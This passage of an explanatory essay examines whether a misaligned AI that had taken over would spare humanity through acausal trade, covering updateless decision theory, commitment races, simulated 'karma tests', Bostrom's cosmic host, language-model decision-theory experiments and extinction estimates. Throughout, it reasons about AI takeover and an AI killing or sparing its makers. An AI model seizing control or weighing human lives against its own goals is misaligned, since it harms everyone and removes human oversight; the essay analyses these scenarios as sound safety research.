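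Soares is right that the reason expires only if both of these possibilities fail. First, nearly all the civilizations that might offer resources in exchange for human survival must have failed as humans did, or preferred to spend those resources on something else. Second, the AI must be unwilling to set aside what it has proved, or must have started with weights that made the bargain a bad one.

Whether the AI still has a reason to spare humans also depends on what it proves about alignment. If it finds that humans were unusually incompetent, it can still expect better-organized civilizations to have succeeded, and an ordinary, updating AI may keep sparing humans in the hope that those civilizations will reward it. If it finds that no evolved species can solve alignment, then no such civilization exists to reward it, and only an updateless AI would still have a trade-based reason to spare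 them.

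## 2018 to 2026: would a powerful AI keep a bargain its knowledge tells against

An AI that has proved humans could never have solved alignment will keep a bargain with their friendly AI only if it is updateless about logic, meaning that it follows the policy it would have chosen before finding the proof. Training might happen to produce such an AI, or an AI might rewrite its own code to become one. Some writers think any capable agent has a reason to do so.

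### Rewriting oneself to keep bargains

In counterfactual mugging, being an agent that pays has an expected value of $4,950 before the coin lands. An agent that expects to refuse afterwards can therefore gain by changing its own code beforehand so that it will pay. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents have strong incentives to make themselves updateless as soon as possible, which is like making many commitments at once. An updateless agent needs no further commitments because it already does what it would have wanted to commit to.

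If the AI starts out following CDT, the rewrite covers fewer bargains than this suggests. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that a CDT agent can commit itself to bargains it expects to face without adopting an acausal theory for situations where it had no chance to commit. Suppose that on Friday it will play Newcomb's problem with two predictors, one that scanned its code last week and one that will scan it on Wednesday. If the agent rewrites itself on Monday, it will commit to taking only one box from the Wednesday predictor, because the rewrite causes that predictor to put in the $1 million. It will commit to taking both boxes from the other predictor, whose prediction it can no longer affect.

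Payers in other branches are like the first predictor, no matter when they make their predictions. So a CDT agent can rewrite itself to be a reliable partner for its neighbours and still have no reason to trade with these payers, unless it thinks they may be simulating it.

An AI that starts out following EDT can also commit to bargains with distant trading partners who made their predictions long ago, because its decision to rewrite itself is evidence about what they predicted. But it will judge each bargain by what it knows when it rewrites itself. If its research has by then lowered its estimate of the chance that humans could have solved alignment from 20% to 2%, the rewritten AI will from then on refuse an offer of ten planets in exchange for one.

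### Whether an updateless agent stays that way

An AI that became updateless could still undo the change later. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves three theorems about when an updateless agent has no wish to modify itself. In the paper's model, a policy gives the agent's response to every observation it might make. Some actions are self-modifications, which fix the agent's response to some other observation.

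The first theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, from its prior. It assumes that the agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, and by assumption the two are worth the same. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. The assumption fails if others reward the agent for what its code looks like, as in Matolcsi's offer, where the AI receives its ten planets only if it has rewritten its code.

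Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because no real agent could work out its response to every possible observation in one calculation. Dai's original design chooses one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a green or a red button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it pressed red the first time, it expects $4 from pressing red and $2 from pressing green. It therefore presses red, even though it would have welcomed a modification that made it press green both times.

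The second theorem assumes that the agent faces no such problems. The third has the agent reason about its own future decisions, but it needs five assumptions. One is that each self-modification changes a single response and cannot trigger further modifications. Another is that the agent can estimate the value of its future choices as well as if it already knew them, which is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

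None of the theorems covers an agent that is uncertain about logic. Logical induction, the market in logical statements described earlier, can start with almost any prices, so what the agent would have committed to at the start is basically arbitrary. It is also unclear what such an agent observes when it thinks. The observation could be its full list of beliefs, but a sentence stating that list would be far longer than any the market has priced so far. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat found a modification that deals with the length problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would make a theorem possible. An earlier attempt by Soto and Demski produced no theorem and led to a version of updateless decision theory that *Understanding Trust* describes as not very good.

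The paper also suggests how an updateless agent might cope with a bad prior. Omega tosses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. If it lands heads, Omega asks for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives $100 to an agent that would have paid. Suppose the agent first sees ten practice tosses and all land heads, so the chance of another head is 11/12.

If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads, paying has an expected loss of $9.17 and an expected gain of $8.33, so the agent refuses. If Omega instead rewards the agent according to how often it would pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent does better by paying, even after ten heads. An updateless agent therefore acts on the practice tosses exactly when Omega takes them into account.

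The same should apply to early evidence about alignment, if computational uncertainty can be made to work this way. Suppose research before the takeover had already reduced humanity's chances to 5%, and those making the offer consider only what an AI would do given that research. Even an updateless AI would then refuse ten planets for one, because the offer is worth accepting only if humanity's chances are above one in eleven. The AI would use this earlier research even though it would ignore a later proof that alignment was hard.

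### How much to learn before committing

Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an AI would fail if it tried to learn everything first and then decide which facts to act on, because that decision would itself depend on what it had learned. An AI that knew exactly when it would need a digit of pi for a quiz show question could plan to calculate the digit then and forget it afterwards. But an AI can rarely predict so precisely how other knowledge will be useful.

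The commenter who proposed that agents ignore observations but update on calculations accepted that such agents would lose some logical bargains. Soto replied that observations and calculations are hard to separate. An AI that reads a digit of pi from a printed table, for example, both makes an observation and learns a logical fact. He also doubted that other agents would all ignore the same information, because an agent that ignores more can sometimes gain at the expense of one that ignores less.

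Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness. He was equally doubtful that they could all set aside roughly the same knowledge to trade with every kind of mind, including humans.

Soto also considered which agents would survive longest. An agent that fixes its policy early bets heavily on its prior, and agents that bet heavily often lose everything. Someone who stakes all their money on each of ten bets, with a 60% chance of doubling it each time, raises their expected wealth with every bet but has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left at the end. This is a weak reason to expect AIs to refuse bargains over human survival, since an AI that gives up a trillionth of its resources risks very little. He also noted a risk on the other side, that agents who always adapt to others may lose most of their resources to agents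 who do not.

### Committing before the other side does

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. Kokotajlo's commitment race is a game of this kind between agents that predict each other. Each gains by fixing its demands before thinking much about the other, since anything it learns about the other's demands may tempt it to give way.

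An AI and its payers could fail in this way to agree on a price for sparing humans. Suppose w is 0.2, so the AI needs at least four planets for the one it gives up, and the payers would go as high as 100. Both sides gain at any price in between. But if the AI has bound itself to refuse less than 90, and the payers have bound themselves to offer no more than 10, the AI kills everyone. Kokotajlo describes two AIs that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different formulas for a fair demand, and many years later end up in all-out war.

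Yudkowsky replied under Kokotajlo's post that sane agents would not behave like this. If he thought an even split of a $10 prize was fair and someone demanded $6, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other side would then expect slightly less than $5, so would gain nothing by demanding more. Payers could treat an AI the same way. If they think 20 planets is fair, the AI's expected gain at that price is 3.2 planets. Its expected gain at 40 planets would be 7.2, so the payers would agree to 40 with a probability just below 44%. An AI that foresaw this would ask for 20. If it asked for 40 anyway, humans would die more than half of the time.

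DiGiovanni thinks this solves the problem only if almost every agent either adopts the same policy or adjusts its demands to agents that have. Those making the offer don't let it depend on the AI's demand because they don't want the AI to exploit them. The AI may refuse to adjust to them for the same reason. Updatelessness doesn't help, because two updateless agents that each ignore the other's demand are again choosing at the same moment, like the two drivers.

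*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an AI could avoid simulating the other side until it had committed. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now hopes only to keep small disagreements from becoming disasters. Dai commented on Kokotajlo's post that he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress.

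Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem was serious. He later wrote that agents shaped by evolution or training would probably start with defences against exploitation, as humans do, which would make aggressive demands less profitable. He had once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was glad that he had been unable to bind himself.

### Whether the bargain is worth keeping

Some critics doubt that an agent should want to be updateless. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who could escape ruin with a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. An agent following functional decision theory refuses, because blackmailers mostly leave alone people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, since the person is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He concedes that neither side can prove its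 judgement from neutral premises.

Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) reply that its followers end up richer. Schwarz answers that FDT agents may do better over a lifetime because they rarely receive threats, but that among people who have received one, those who pay do much better. An AI that has proved that alignment was hard is in a similar position to someone already being blackmailed, since among AIs with that proof, the ones that kill everyone end up with slightly more paperclips.

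In another of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children in this position, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable, while a follower of CDT has none and is better off.

Schwarz would rather change what agents want. A CDT agent that cares as much about her twin's prison sentence as about her own will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and one with enough pride will refuse a blackmailer. Similarly, an AI that valued keeping bargains for its own sake could spare humans without being updateless. But anyone who could reliably give an AI that value could probably make it care somewhat about humans instead, and would not need a bargain to protect them.

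In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, DiGiovanni objected that he intrinsically cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason why his choices now should fit what his earlier self would have wanted. Dai found this puzzling because, if only one world is real, the later self knows more about which one it is, so it seems strange that the earlier self would ever want to overrule it. DiGiovanni replied that the two selves have different incentives. The traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker gains from a prediction that she will pay, but once she reaches the cash machine she is better off keeping her money.

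An AI that shared DiGiovanni's values would drop its bargain with a friendly AI that could never have existed. It could still trade with distant civilizations that do exist, unless it followed causal decision theory. Its values therefore rule out only the version of the argument that depends on logical uncertainty.

In the same exchange, Dai said he no longer fully endorsed updateless decision theory, which he had introduced 15 years earlier. He still thought it was better than any other specific approach, but it had many open problems and he thought someone might replace it. He was more strongly opposed to building it into AIs, because they might keep it forever if the theory never gave them a reason to abandon it. The theorems in *Understanding Trust* describe conditions under which this would happen.

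### What training selects for

An AI may not follow the best decision theory, because training shapes how it makes decisions. DiGiovanni doubts that real-world success favours acausal theories. CDT agents that can read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, for example by running a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. They can also commit in advance to any policy that looks beneficial. In reinforcement learning, a developer strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and DiGiovanni adds that some kinds of it push agents towards CDT.

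Training can teach copies of a language model to defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. The developer samples many answers from the same model, scores each against the others, and reinforces those that beat the average. If 80% of the answers cooperate, a cooperating answer scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average and a defecting one scores 1.6. Training therefore makes the model defect more, until every copy defects and scores 0.

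In 2026 researchers trained Moonshot's model Kimi K2.6 in this way. It became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory when asked directly. Of its answers to 130 questions about decision theory, 24 moved from the EDT side to the CDT side and 2 moved the other way. The training was much simpler than what companies use for their products, so the result shows that such a shift can happen but gives little idea of its likely size.

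Training could also reward a model for paying on logical bets, since a model that always pays gains overall when it bets on many different digits of pi. To keep a bargain about the difficulty of alignment, the AI would have to extend that habit to a single bet on which it never collects.

### How language models answer

In December 2024, Oesterheld and other researchers published a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents do. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the set has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as what an agent following evidential decision theory would do in a given case, and 130 that ask for the model's own view. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. Random guessing gets 40% of the 407 right.

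According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, the 2024 paper found that models with more skill at decision theory, and models with higher general ability, were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The post's own tests found that models from early 2026 took one box, but chose to smoke when told of a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. FDT supports both choices, while standard EDT supports only one-boxing.

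Newer models understand the subject very well. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the 407 questions correctly. An AI able to take over the world would therefore probably recognize an acausal trade.

The trend in attitudes has also continued. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding, from its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models view EDT more favourably. The correlation between skill and rejecting CDT is 0.97 among Anthropic's models, but only about 0.55 among OpenAI's.

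These answers are weak evidence about updatelessness, because EDT and updateless theories give the same answer to most of the questions. Emery Cooper, who checked the question set, reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7's answers did not fully match EDT. She set aside 16 that also measured something else. Of the remaining 17, only 2 distinguished ordinary EDT from its updateless version. One of the questions she set aside asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends, and a model can answer no without preferring CDT.

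Models usually name FDT or something close to it when researchers ask them directly which decision theory they prefer. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in 100 out of 100 trials. But in another test, Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem by default, and took one only after it was told to set aside what philosophers think. Its answers seem to depend partly on who it thinks it is agreeing with. The models were also trained on a great deal of writing from LessWrong, where most people favour one-boxing. Even an AI that sincerely followed FDT would not have to pay if the bargain depended on a digit it had calculated.

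### How language models play

Games test what a model does as well as what it endorses. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time when similarity wasn't mentioned. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but went back to never cooperating at higher scores.

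The models' written reasoning suggests that most of those that cooperated did so for their own benefit. They often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, then worked out which choice would benefit them more. They mostly showed no concern for the other player's welfare. An AI that wants only paperclips would have to reason this way to trade with payers. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos studied more than 200,000 decisions and found that models cooperate as much with a stranger whose choices match theirs as with a copy of themselves.

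But the cooperation was fragile. Some models cooperated less when the score measured differences instead of similarities. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random scores, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players, which is a bad sign for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which involves countless players.

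In all these games the model chooses before it knows how the other player has acted, and gives up only points. An AI that has proved alignment was hard already knows it will get nothing from humanity's friendly AI, and sparing humans takes real resources. In a closer test, a model would calculate a digit of pi and then be asked to give up something it had been trained to pursue, on the grounds that it would have accepted a bet on that digit beforehand. Even a model that agreed might act differently after years of rewriting its own code.

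## 2024 to 2026: who would pay, for what, and how likely it is

An AI willing to keep acausal bargains would spare humans only if it believed that someone wanted them spared and had some idea of what that party would accept. The insurance schemes of late 2024 would not protect humans from an AI that proved humanity never had a chance. In April 2025, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposed a way to stop any AI from being certain of that.

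### Tests for agents with edited logic

The post supposes that humans eventually build a friendly superintelligence and use it to simulate other worlds. The simulators can't make 2 + 2 equal 5, but they can edit the inhabitants' minds to accept falsehoods in place of certain mathematical truths, and edit what the inhabitants observe to match. If an inhabitant notices a contradiction, the simulators rewind its thinking and edit it again.

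The edits concern what the post calls Kingmaker Logic, the part of logic that determines which kind of agent ends up ruling a universe. If aligning a superintelligence is very hard, for example, misaligned AIs will rule. In one simulated world, the rulers are a group of old women who have mastered magic, and whenever they reason from first principles they find a proof that magic must exist. The simulators watch for a few years to see how the women treat weaker people, then take them out of the simulation and tell them the truth. Rulers who showed mercy get control of real resources, and the rest become ordinary citizens. The simulators don't punish the rest, because the simulators might be in such a test themselves.

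An AI that had taken over and proved that humans were bound to lose would be in the same position as these rulers. It couldn't rule out that somebody had edited its mathematics, so it couldn't rule out being rewarded for mercy. Its uncertainty is about which situation it is in, as in Dai's reading of the bet on a digit of pi, but more calculation can't remove that uncertainty because the AI doubts its own calculations.

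An AI's doubt about whether it is being tested could last forever and still be too small to change what it does. One reader objected that a plan made by humans is little evidence of what other civilizations do, and that a civilization without an alignment problem would have no reason to run such tests. The author replied that any civilization might run them if one side in a conflict feared losing everything. But the author agreed that the AI would see a test as only a remote possibility, and hoped this would be enough to make it devote a billionth of its universe to kindness.

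The basic inequality implies that giving up a billionth of a universe for a reward of another whole universe is worthwhile once w reaches about one in a billion. If the reward is only ten times what the AI gave up, w must exceed one in eleven. The post therefore relies on the simulators' universe being far larger than the simulated one. Vassar's objection to Nelson also applies, since other simulators might reward something else.

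### What an unknown simulator would want

In a long reply to the post, Matolcsi asked how an AI that doubts logic could work out who was testing it and what they valued. The AI might not see kindness towards weaker agents as an obvious thing to test, as it seems to humans. It might wonder whether rocks count as agents, or whether its simulators are crystal people who object to anyone breaking rocks in other universes. It might also ask why it should keep existing agents alive instead of creating new ones. Matolcsi thinks every proposal for acausal trade has this problem to some extent, because the AI has to guess why its simulators would care about humans and not, say, octopuses.

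The author answered that the AI could be kind to every weaker creature, since it could reach about 10^22 stars. Giving one star each to a billion kinds of creature would use one part in ten trillion of those stars. Matolcsi agreed that there was room for both humans and mosquitoes, but not for everything that "agent" and "existing" might be stretched to cover. For example, an AI that could not break any rocks would have little material left to build with.

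If somebody may have edited an AI's logic, the AI can't rely on the usual assumption that simulators with simple wishes are more likely than simulators with complicated ones. It also can't assume that evolution has made a taste for torture rare among simulators, because beings in a world with a different logic may not have evolved.

The author then suggested a narrower version, in which the simulators would edit only the AI's beliefs about how likely AIs are to defeat humans, and would reward it directly for sharing with the humans in front of it. This removes much of the difficulty, because the AI would have a stated offer, as it does in Nelson's scheme. Matolcsi thought it might work, though he wasn't sure the concept of "humans" would still make sense where logic was different. He concluded that trades across different logics were worth trying eventually, but had a decent chance of not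 working.

### Starting with the nearest branches

Matolcsi would start with a bargain between the winners of the AI race in all the Everett branches that have split off since the day ChatGPT came out. Some of these winners would be human groups and others misaligned AIs. They share almost all of their history, so they can guess fairly well what the others want. The date is also a Schelling point, a choice that stands out enough for parties to settle on it without communicating.

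Once they had an agreement, the members would bargain as a group with winners in branches that split off earlier, then with winners in worlds where other physical facts differ, and finally with winners in worlds where logic differs. Matolcsi, who got this picture largely from a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, expects each step to be harder and less effective than the one before.

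However, if the AI learns that alignment was hard, it will expect the coalition of nearby branches to consist almost entirely of AIs. Distant civilizations' chances of solving alignment depend less on humanity's, but the AI knows less about what they want and has less reason to think they care about humans. The AI's remaining trading partners must therefore be different enough from humans to have solved alignment, but similar enough to want humans alive.

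*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes that humans send a message asking aliens to treat an AI more favourably if it has treated its creators well, and promising to do the same for any AI the aliens create. Future AIs would also read the message in their training data. Aliens who received it could reward the AI when they met it. But if the nearest aliens are at least 100 million light years away, as Matolcsi estimates, the AI would have to decide what to do with humans long before they could answer.

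### The cosmic host

An AI would not have to work out each coalition separately if the most powerful agents everywhere already followed common norms. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft in outline form, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilizations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways it could. For example, our world might be a simulation, or the universe might be infinite and contain infinitely many advanced civilizations.

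The host could influence agents in places it can't reach. In a region it controls, it would do something those agents care about, and make this depend on its prediction of how they behave. This is acausal trade on terms that a large group has already settled. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working out the norms and understanding the reasons to respect them. He expects it to comply if those reasons are prudential, meaning that respecting the norms serves its own interests. If the reasons are moral, it might comply only if it had moral motives.

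An AI that wants only paperclips would therefore have only the prudential reasons, and Bostrom points out that some of these might not last, because they may depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed civilization would no longer have. He compares this to a veil of ignorance, behind which imperfectly moral people choose fairer rules because they don't yet know their own position. He is writing about a later stage of humanity, but the point applies equally to an AI that learns it is on the winning side.

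Bostrom suggests that the host may care about the welfare of individuals in places it doesn't control, though he does not claim that the norms would protect an AI's makers. He also thinks the host may prefer newcomers whose wants are easily satisfied. This seems to favour human values, since most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100. If misaligned AIs tend to want unlimited resources for competing goals, the host may prefer that humans solve alignment. But if misaligned AIs all want the same thing and make up most of the host, it may prefer that humans fail.

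A host that would have liked humans to succeed might still have no use for them once they had failed, since the new AI could be a good trading partner whether or not its makers were alive. A norm against killing one's makers seems most likely if many members of the host began as creatures who feared their own AIs, and least likely if most members are AIs that killed their makers.

In March 2026 a critique on LessWrong set out Bostrom's assumptions as a ladder in which each rung depends on the ones below:

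1. Advanced civilizations are rational in some recognizable sense.
2. At least some of them can coordinate at a very large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about the universe as a whole.
4. Some of those preferences give others a moral or prudential reason to comply.
5. A superintelligence can discover what the preferences are.

The critique gives reasons to doubt each of them. Civilizations might hide from possible enemies, take no interest in what happens elsewhere, or stay dormant for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing. Communicating an agreement between stars could take millennia. Acausal coordination avoids the delay but requires minds that reason alike, and human-like reasoning may be a rare accident of evolution. An AI that has not observed aliens might also be unable to tell whether a host exists.

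Suppose, with invented numbers, that each rung has a 70% chance of holding if the ones below it do. The chance that all five hold is then about 17%. If there is a 30% chance that the norms protect an AI's makers, the probability drops to about 5%. That could still be enough, because a w of 1 in 500 makes up for a year's delay when the offer is one part in ten million. But the AI would also have to allow for the chance that the host rewards something incompatible with human survival. An even balance between hosts that want humans alive and hosts that want something else done with them would therefore weaken the argument more than the long chain of assumptions does.

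The critique also proposes a minimal set of norms that many kinds of civilization might share: keep accurate beliefs, give some weight to every being that can be harmed, prioritize preventing extreme suffering, cooperate with similar agents and avoid irreversible destruction. Most of these norms count against killing humans, but the priority on preventing suffering might not if the AI expected human lives to contain a great deal of it.

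### What language models do with the idea

A sequel, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, describes tests of whether language models will adopt the host's point of view. The author started with 37 clauses based on an early constitution Anthropic published for its models. Six delegates, one representing the host and the others various schools of ethics, proposed amendments. The final versions were for an AI that gave the host either a 10% or a 90% chance of being real.

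Each model read one of these constitutions in its prompt, or none, and then responded to 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. It had to choose between an answer that put human welfare first, one that put reducing suffering first, and one that followed the host's norms. The author ran most of the tests three times.

Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's answer 18% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 chose it 3% to 7% of the time. The 90% constitution raised Gemini's figure by 17 percentage points, and the 10% constitution lowered it by 15. Opus 4.6 moved by only 3 points under the 90% constitution. Another constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, keeping only the idea of choosing policies as if for all similar agents, and it moved Gemini by 25 points. Gemini therefore seems to respond to the decision theory and not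 just to mentions of aliens. But this constitution also lacked a rule to prioritize preventing suffering, which may explain part of the difference.

That rule had a strong effect in a scenario where following the host meant letting trillions of simulated beings suffer. Several models chose the host's answer without a constitution but abandoned it under the 90% version. One of them, a Qwen3 reasoning model, wrote that if similar agents everywhere tolerated such suffering, they would destroy the basis for any cooperation. An AI could use the same argument against killing its makers.

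The models' choices are weak evidence of whether the host's norms would spare humans. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the author designed the scenarios so that reasoning about the host and ordinary alignment reasoning would lead to different answers. The tests therefore build in the assumption that following the host can mean sacrificing human welfare. Language models also wrote the scenarios, and most of the models tested now have more capable successors.

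### What a payer would get

Payers who want humanity to survive could mean several things by it.

| What the payer wants | What the AI has to do | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| People living freely on Earth | Keep the Earth habitable and leave people alone | People now alive, their descendants and their societies |
| People living in shelters or a space station | House everyone, then use the Earth | People now alive, under the AI's control |
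| Uploads | Scan everyone's brain and run the scans as conscious people | People now alive, if a running copy is the same person |
| Stored brain scans | Scan everyone and keep the data | Nobody, unless someone later runs the scans |
| New humans made elsewhere | Nothing | Beings like humans, but nobody now alive |

Only the first clearly preserves humanity in the ordinary sense. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, counts uploads as survival if people consent to them or would accept them on reflection, and otherwise as death. He considers humanity extinct if a takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years, even if the AI later creates unrelated humans. As Soares had argued, payers who would be content with new humans don't need the AI.

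One commenter on LessWrong estimated that a space station with an apartment for every person would take about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, a billionth of the Earth's volume. The commenter also thought that scanning billions of brains would strain a very young AI's resources, so it might have to keep people alive until it had grown.

Another commenter, replying to Greenblatt, argued that an AI hoping to trade would rather store scans, because it would have to decide without knowing who is out there or what they would offer. Scans would appeal to the widest range of buyers, including some merely curious about humans, and the AI could use the scans to rebuild the solar system later. It would lose only the buyers who insisted that nobody's life be interrupted.

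Greenblatt replied that keeping people physically alive takes little more than scanning them, since either way the main loss is the delay while the AI rounds everyone up. He would also be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something most humans consider as bad as death. Bidders can reduce the risk by offering much less for scans, as Matolcsi does, but this works only if the AI knows of the offer before it acts.

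Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar problem in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page is about an AI's own preferences and does not discuss trade. If an AI spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", it might put everyone's digitized brain into a simulation, where the first people to master the system would become permanent dictators. It might also count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them.

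The AI's other preferences could distort the result further, just as people who love nature might still remove its parasites. A trading partner can state terms and withhold the reward if the AI breaks them, which puts it in a better position than someone relying on the AI's vague goodwill. But if the partner has a strange idea of human welfare, the AI would be rewarded for treating humans according to that idea.

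### Estimates and what they rest on

If misaligned AIs take over, Greenblatt expects about half of the people then alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. They might care a little about humans for the humans' sake, or respond to acausal trade, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), possible simulators, or aliens they expect to meet.

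He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for example because the AI is impatient or in a race with other AIs. That leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. After adjusting for the possibility of stronger motives and of AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial growth kills everyone. He adds 4% for AIs that want to kill humans or do something equally bad to them. He also gives a 5% chance that the takeover itself kills everyone if industrial growth doesn't.

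The 85% therefore covers much more than acausal trade. In later comments, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to use at least one part in ten billion of their resources to keep humans alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide a large enough incentive, if the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for something else. If these two reasons are independent, there is about an 84% chance that at least one holds. But if there is only an even chance that both of his conditions for trade are met, the figure drops to about 59%. Greenblatt also accepts that the AIs' caring and the trade incentive are correlated, which would lower it further.

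A commenter under the notes accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10% to 15%. That estimate included 1% for AIs that care about humans, 1% for trade with Everett branches where humans solved alignment, and 5% to 10% for trade with aliens, acausal or in person. If the total is 12% and the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning stays the same, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from about 70% to about 10%. Faville's 30% for insurance trades lies between the commenter's view and Greenblatt's.

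Much of their disagreement is about who would offer the AI something for sparing us. The commenter thinks that if AI kills us, many things will have gone wrong at once, so the branches where humans survived will be too sparse to offer much. The commenter also thinks aliens would have to regret our absence in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. Greenblatt thinks some powerful beings very likely care about human survival even if alignment is very hard, because there may be aliens or AIs more competent than we are. A tiny fraction of them would be enough if they spent a significant share of their resources on it. These beings could still exist even if the AI had proved that humans were bound to fail, in which case human-run branches would be rare or absent.

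Soares, replying to Greenblatt, doubted that AIs were likely to sell copies of humans to aliens. He was happy to acknowledge the possibility, but considered it exotic and close enough to death that a basic warning about AI need not mention it. Another reply, written in 2026, put expected deaths after a takeover at about 89%. Its author thought that humans would fight back if an AI began to make the Earth uninhabitable, and that an AI strong enough to defeat them would probably kill nearly everyone. In such a war, a small motive to spare humans might not be enough to save them.

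None of these figures is based on observed cases, because nobody has observed a payer or seen an AI give up anything substantial in an acausal trade. Greenblatt calls his notes speculative and fairly low-effort, and he sets aside the complications that would arise if our world were a simulation. He doesn't think people should act very differently if the chance of extinction after a takeover is 90% rather than 10%, because even the survivors would have lost control of the future.
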